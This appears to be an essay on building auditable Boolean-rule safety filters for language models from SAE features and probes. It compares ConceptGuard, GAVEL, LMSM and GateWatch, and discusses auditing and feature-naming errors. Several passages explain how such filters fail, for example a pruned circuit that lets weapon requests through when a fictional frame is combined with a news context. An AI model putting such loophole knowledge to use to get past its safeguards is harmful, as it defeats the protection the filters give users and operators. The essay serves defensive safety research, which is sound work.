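An operator can avoid choosing among surrogates by deploying a Boolean formula instead of an opaque trained filter and blocking whatever the formula covers. The formula determines every decision from the predicate values, so it has 100% fidelity and is sound and complete by construction. As with a Truth Table Net, the designers get exact rules by restricting the filter's form in advance. If the auditor can confirm that the published formula is the one in use, the operator can't substitute a surrogate that makes the filter look better than it is.

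When the filter is itself a rule set, a mistake in the formula changes what the filter blocks. Leaving w AND i AND f out of an extracted rule set for the weapons filter hides some of the filter's blocks, but leaving it out of a deployed rule set allows those requests. The auditor no longer has to check whether the rules match the filter, only whether they match the operator's policy.

A formula about text still requires a way to determine whether each of its predicates is true. Four recent systems do this using the activations of the language model they protect. The systems differ in how they choose the predicates and who writes the rules.

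### Rules that people write

Aswal and Hudelot (2025) described the first version of ConceptGuard in *LLMSymGuard*. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the first block of a small Llama model and kept the 134 of its 8,192 features that responded to meaningful words and not to stock phrases. A predicate is true when one of these features exceeds its threshold.

The tested rules count how many features fire. Blocking a prompt when any feature fires caught 92.8% of harmful prompts but also blocked 91.2% of harmless ones. The best rule, which requires at least eight features to fire on the same token, caught 78.8% of harmful prompts and blocked 21.6% of harmless ones. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 caught 39.2% of harmful prompts with no false alarms. The thresholds came from a search for the best-performing settings, so results on new prompts may be worse.

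Like the policy with 11 warning signs, the counting rule is easy to state but very long in DNF, with about 2.1 trillion terms. Individual features don't explain much either, because each of the 134 responded strongly to several categories of harm.

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) starts from 23 concepts chosen by its designers, including "threaten", "taxation" and "create content". A language model wrote a few hundred example sentences for each concept. The protected model then revised each sentence while instructed to think about the concept, and a small network learned to recognise the resulting activations. In most experiments, a predicate became true once the network detected its concept anywhere in the conversation. People can write the rules, or language-model agents can draft them from a policy description.

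The rule against election propaganda is

create content AND electoral politics.

An auditor can see without running anything that this rule also covers a neutral guide to voting. The rule may suit an operator who wants no election content at all, but it would be too broad for one who objects only to propaganda. If the filter were opaque, the auditor would have to test it to find this out.

On Mistral-7B, GAVEL detected an average of 95.5% of misuse conversations across nine categories. In the main results, its false-alarm rates on harmless conversations about related subjects were at most 2%. The rates for racism and e-commerce scams were zero in those results, but 9% and 14% in a separate comparison of detector inputs. On two collections of ordinary conversations, the false-alarm rates were 0.8% and 8.8%. The 8.8% rate is far above the 0.05% in Anthropic's trial and would be hard to accept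 in a deployed filter.

*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents LMSM, a framework that accepts predicates from several sources. The operator chooses a policy made of rules, and any rule that fires can refuse a request or stop the answer. No rule can cancel another's refusal, so adding a rule can only make the policy stricter.

Their most effective policy uses 15 probes. On Qwen3-4B, it cut the share of HarmBench attacks that got a harmful answer from 39.4% to 3.3%, while wrongful refusals on a set of harmless prompts rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. But each of its predicates is the verdict of a trained classifier. Any opaque filter can be written as an exact rule set this way, with the single predicate "the score is above the threshold", but an auditor would learn nothing from it.

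Other LMSM policies use features from an SAE or a transcoder, a similar model that re-expresses a layer's computation. Each rule is an m-of-n test on a few features, which a search picked by comparing harmful and benign prompts. The transcoder's cybercrime rule alone cut successful cybercrime attacks from 46.5% to 1.0%, with wrongful refusals at 2.7%. Some rules were less specific than their titles suggested. The SAE's rule for illegal activity fired on 33% of prompts about illegal activity and 37% of prompts about chemical and biological harm.

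| System | Source of predicates | Source of rules | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptGuard | 134 SAE features | Designers | 78.8% of harmful prompts | 21.6% |
| GAVEL | 23 trained concept detectors | People or language-model agents | 95.5% of misuse conversations | 0% to 14% on related subjects; 0.8% and 8.8% on ordinary conversations |
| LMSM, probe policy | 15 probes | Operator, with fitted thresholds | Successful attacks cut from 39.4% to 3.3% | 3.1% |
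| GateWatch | SAE features from 42 layers | Learned from labelled examples | 80.49% accuracy over 24 tasks | Not reported separately |

The tests used different models and prompts, so the table doesn't rank the systems.

### How GateWatch builds a circuit

GateWatch leaves the formula to an algorithm. Its developers used the language model Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for it. Each filter is a small circuit of logic gates, built as follows:

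1. Turn features into bits. A feature fires at a token if its activation exceeds a threshold supplied with the SAE. Three bits record whether it fires at the last token, anywhere in the text, and at least twice. Over 42 layers, this gives about two million bits.
2. Select. Rank the bits by the difference between how often they are on for one label and for the other, as J-Miner does, and keep the top K.
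3. Build. Construct candidate circuits by three methods, with a limit of five or ten two-input gates.
4. Choose. Keep the circuit that is most accurate on a validation set, which usually has 100 examples.

The first construction method, Search, tries formulas made from AND, OR, NOT and XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The second, Train, starts with a network in which every gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 two-input Boolean functions. It adjusts the weights on labelled examples, then keeps only the function with the largest weight at each gate.

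Compile, the third method, converts a trained linear probe. Suppose that a probe for the weapons example blocks when

2.96w + 3.04i + 1.02f − 0.97n − 5.5 ≥ 0.

GateWatch multiplies all the numbers by a common scale and rounds them. With a scale of 10, the condition becomes

30w + 30i + 10f − 10n − 55 ≥ 0.

It then passes this condition to hardware synthesis tools, which chip designers use to turn a description of a computation into logic gates. The inputs are bits and the weights are fixed, so the condition is a Boolean function with one answer for each of the 16 combinations. The tools can build the weights into the circuit and remove the arithmetic, leaving

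w AND i AND (f OR NOT n).

Synthesis is exact because every simplification preserves the output for every combination of inputs, but the rounding before it may not be exact. For example, with a scale of 0.4, the weights of f and n would round to zero and the result would be w AND i.

On the 24 tasks, the exact circuits averaged 6,157 gates. Their accuracy was 79.17%, the same as the rounded probes', but they were too large for a person to read. GateWatch therefore prunes them. It tries replacing each gate's output with 0, with 1 or with either of the gate's inputs, and measures how much each change lowers validation accuracy. It makes the replacements that lower accuracy least, runs synthesis again to remove gates that have become redundant, and repeats until the circuit fits the limit or stops shrinking.

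Pruning changes the function. If the weapons circuit had to lose one of its three gates, and the auditor's 300 inputs served as the validation set, the change that added the fewest errors would replace (f OR NOT n) with NOT n. The new circuit, w AND i AND NOT n, gets only two of the 300 inputs wrong. MaxSAT drops the same rare case when errors carry a low penalty, but pruning alters the filter itself. Anyone could then get weapon instructions by combining a fictional frame with a news context. With 100 validation examples drawn from similar traffic, there is about an even chance that none would contain this combination, and pruning would appear to cause no errors.

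### How accurate the circuits are

Search did best on average. With at most five gates, its circuits reached 80.49% accuracy over the 24 tasks, using an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates. A linear probe on all 16,000 or so features of one SAE reached 81.66%, and the best probe on raw activations reached 83.84%. The difference between the circuits and the SAE probe was not statistically significant. Running a thousand circuits alongside the language model left it with 97% to 98% of its normal throughput.

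In the main comparison, the circuits can read every token at all 42 layers, while the other probes read only the last token at layer 20. When the developers restricted the circuits to the same access, accuracy fell to 74.02%, 7.64 points below the SAE probe's.

Using Boolean logic seems to reduce accuracy very little. The developers gave the bits from each five-gate Search circuit to logistic regression, decision trees and two other kinds of classifier, which reached 80.39% to 80.61% accuracy. Keeping so few bits limits accuracy, just as the predicates limit fidelity.

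The circuits beat the SAE probe by an average of 2.57 points on 13 tasks where the answer depends on which topics or tones appear in a text, such as recognising spam or sentiment. They trailed it by 5.58 points on 11 tasks that depend on relations between ideas or sentences, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Many safety decisions seem to depend on such relations. For example, a request about a poison may name the same substances and symptoms whether the user wants to treat someone who has been poisoned or to poison someone.

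Only a few of the tasks resemble safety filtering. On toxicity, the circuit got 88 of 99 test examples right and the SAE probe got 84, but a four-example difference is too small to rank them. On spam, the circuit was 95.95% accurate and the SAE probe 98.29%. The circuit's 98.84% accuracy on AI-generated text is weak evidence that it works, because 98.8% of the test examples belonged to one class and always predicting that class could have done as well. The developers did not test GateWatch on live traffic or on AI agents behaving unsafely.

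### What an auditor can check exactly

A five-gate circuit has at most six inputs, so its truth table has at most 64 rows. Without sampling, an auditor can read the decision in every row, find the shortest equivalent rule set and prove whether two versions of the filter always make the same decisions. However, XOR gates can make even the shortest rule set long. If five of them combine six bits, the shortest DNF has 32 terms of six literals each.

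Explicit rules also make individual decisions easier to trace. LMSM records which rule caused each refusal. Zhang and colleagues could calculate what any subset of its SAE or transcoder rules would have released from a single run in which the rules were evaluated but not enforced. For the full rule set, this calculation agreed with the deployed policy to within a percentage point. An auditor could use the same calculation to find which harmless requests a particular rule stops.

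The rules leave out parts of how the system works, though. LMSM's main probe policy evaluates them once, after the 64th token of an answer, and never checks later text. The operator has to decide separately what happens to shorter answers.

The system must also apply the formula to the right data. Servers process many requests together and reuse the space finished requests occupied, so they need mechanisms to keep each request's evidence separate. When Zhang and colleagues removed these mechanisms without changing the detectors or the rules, one policy released 878 responses to HarmBench prompts that it had previously refused. Numerical error also matters, but less. When the GateWatch team ran the same circuits on two software systems, 14 of 7,014 predictions differed, probably because some features were close to their thresholds.

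An auditor should also find out whether a language model takes part in the decision. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that some guardrails meant to be deterministic rely on language models to write the rules or carry them out. If a model only drafts the rules, people can check them before deployment, but if it also interprets them at run time, the written rules alone no longer determine the decision.

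### When a predicate has the wrong name

GateWatch takes its feature names from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of SAE features. The names don't affect which features it selects, and some of the resulting rules look absurd. One circuit classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical with 80% accuracy. Neuronpedia describes one of the circuit's three features as related to growth, financial performance and scientific findings, and another as related to legal terms and evidence. The circuit evidently responds to something useful, but the names don't show what it is.

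*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual way to name features. A language model reads a sample of texts that activate a feature to different degrees and writes a description of the feature. The model then predicts from the description alone where the feature will be active in other texts.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses separate tests for whether a feature's description is too broad or too narrow. To test whether it is too broad, the researchers have a model write new texts that fit the description, then check whether the feature activates. To test whether it is too narrow, they check whether the description matches texts already known to activate the feature. These tests resemble precision and recall for a rule.

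Published names can be badly wrong. In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia describes a feature as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description never activated it. The feature responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature's automatic description was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. *FADE* (2025) found wrong and overly broad descriptions in Gemma Scope, the collection that GateWatch uses. One cause was that the texts used for naming omitted some concepts, such as line breaks.

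The right name for an SAE feature is hard to determine. According to *DECODE* (2026), there are no true descriptions to check names against, and naming methods often contradict each other. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) accordingly treats its labels as brief reading aids rather than definitive names. Some concepts may have no feature to name. *Projecting Assumptions*, by Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, showed that every SAE is built on assumptions about how a model represents concepts, and that these assumptions limit which concepts it can find.

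Naming errors bring back the problem of fidelity, because the auditor reads the names of the features while the filter evaluates the features themselves. If a rule has four predicates and each name gives the wrong value for 5% of texts, an auditor who relies on the names could mispredict the filter on up to 20% of texts, even though the formula is exact. In the weapons example, a feature named "news context" might respond to dates, and the auditor would again mistake a loophole for an exception for journalism.

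Nobody appears to have measured this kind of fidelity for the four systems. *GateWatch* acknowledges that its feature names are sometimes wrong and that it did not test whether practitioners understand the circuits better than a linear probe's largest weights. GAVEL's names are probably safer because its designers chose each concept before training the detector, but a detector can still learn something other than the concept its training examples were meant to convey.

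An auditor can test each feature's name by having people judge a sample of texts on which the feature fires and a sample on which it doesn't. Designers can also allow for uncertain predicates. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) proposed a system that makes no decision when its prediction is uncertain and lets a person confirm the doubtful concepts. *PL-Guard* (2026) gives each predicate a probability and carries the uncertainty through its policy rules. The protected model complied with far fewer unsafe requests than the unprotected one, but it also refused more harmless requests.

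### Should operators build readable filters or explain opaque ones?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in 2019. Rudin argued that a surrogate used to explain an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect surrogate would make the opaque model unnecessary. Readers of the explanation may not know where it is wrong. Rudin also disputed the idea that a model must be opaque to be accurate. When the data have meaningful features, carefully built simple models often do as well as complex ones. Where many models perform almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

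Fairwashing supports the first argument, since manipulated surrogates can have high fidelity. The second argument has weaker support for safety filters. Boolean circuits matched more complex classifiers when both used the same few bits, but raw text doesn't come with meaningful features. The bits come from a neural network, and probes with access to all its activations at one layer were more accurate on average than the circuits.

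Critics of Rudin's position can cite Zachary Lipton's 2016 point that simple models often need heavily processed inputs to compete with neural networks, and that those inputs may be harder to understand than the original data. In GateWatch, for example, the three or four gates are easy to follow, but each feature is a threshold on a weighted sum of 3,584 activations.

Another objection is that reliability may matter more than understanding. The philosopher Alex John London noted in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On GateWatch's 24 tasks, the circuits make about 33,500 more errors per million decisions than the best activation probes. In a safety filter, each of those errors would let a harmful request through or block a legitimate one. Readability also doesn't guarantee better oversight. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues,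 people who saw a small, transparent model of apartment prices predicted its output more accurately but were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

I find Rudin's argument convincing for the formula but much less convincing for the predicates. An exact formula removes one source of error and lets an auditor find policy mistakes, such as GAVEL's broad election rule, just by reading it. It is most useful when people can check the predicates independently. For a policy that depends on subtle relations within a text, the loss of accuracy may outweigh these benefits.

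Operators can also run readable rules beside an opaque filter and let either one block a request. Every rule is then sound for the whole system, because the opaque filter can't reverse a block. Combining filters can also improve protection. When Zhang and colleagues added Llama Guard 3 to their probe policy, harmful answers to HarmBench prompts fell from 1.7% to 0.5% by a second judge's count, while wrongful refusals rose only from 3.1% to 3.3%. If readable rules replaced the probes, an auditor would need to extract rules only for the blocks that the deployed rules don't explain.
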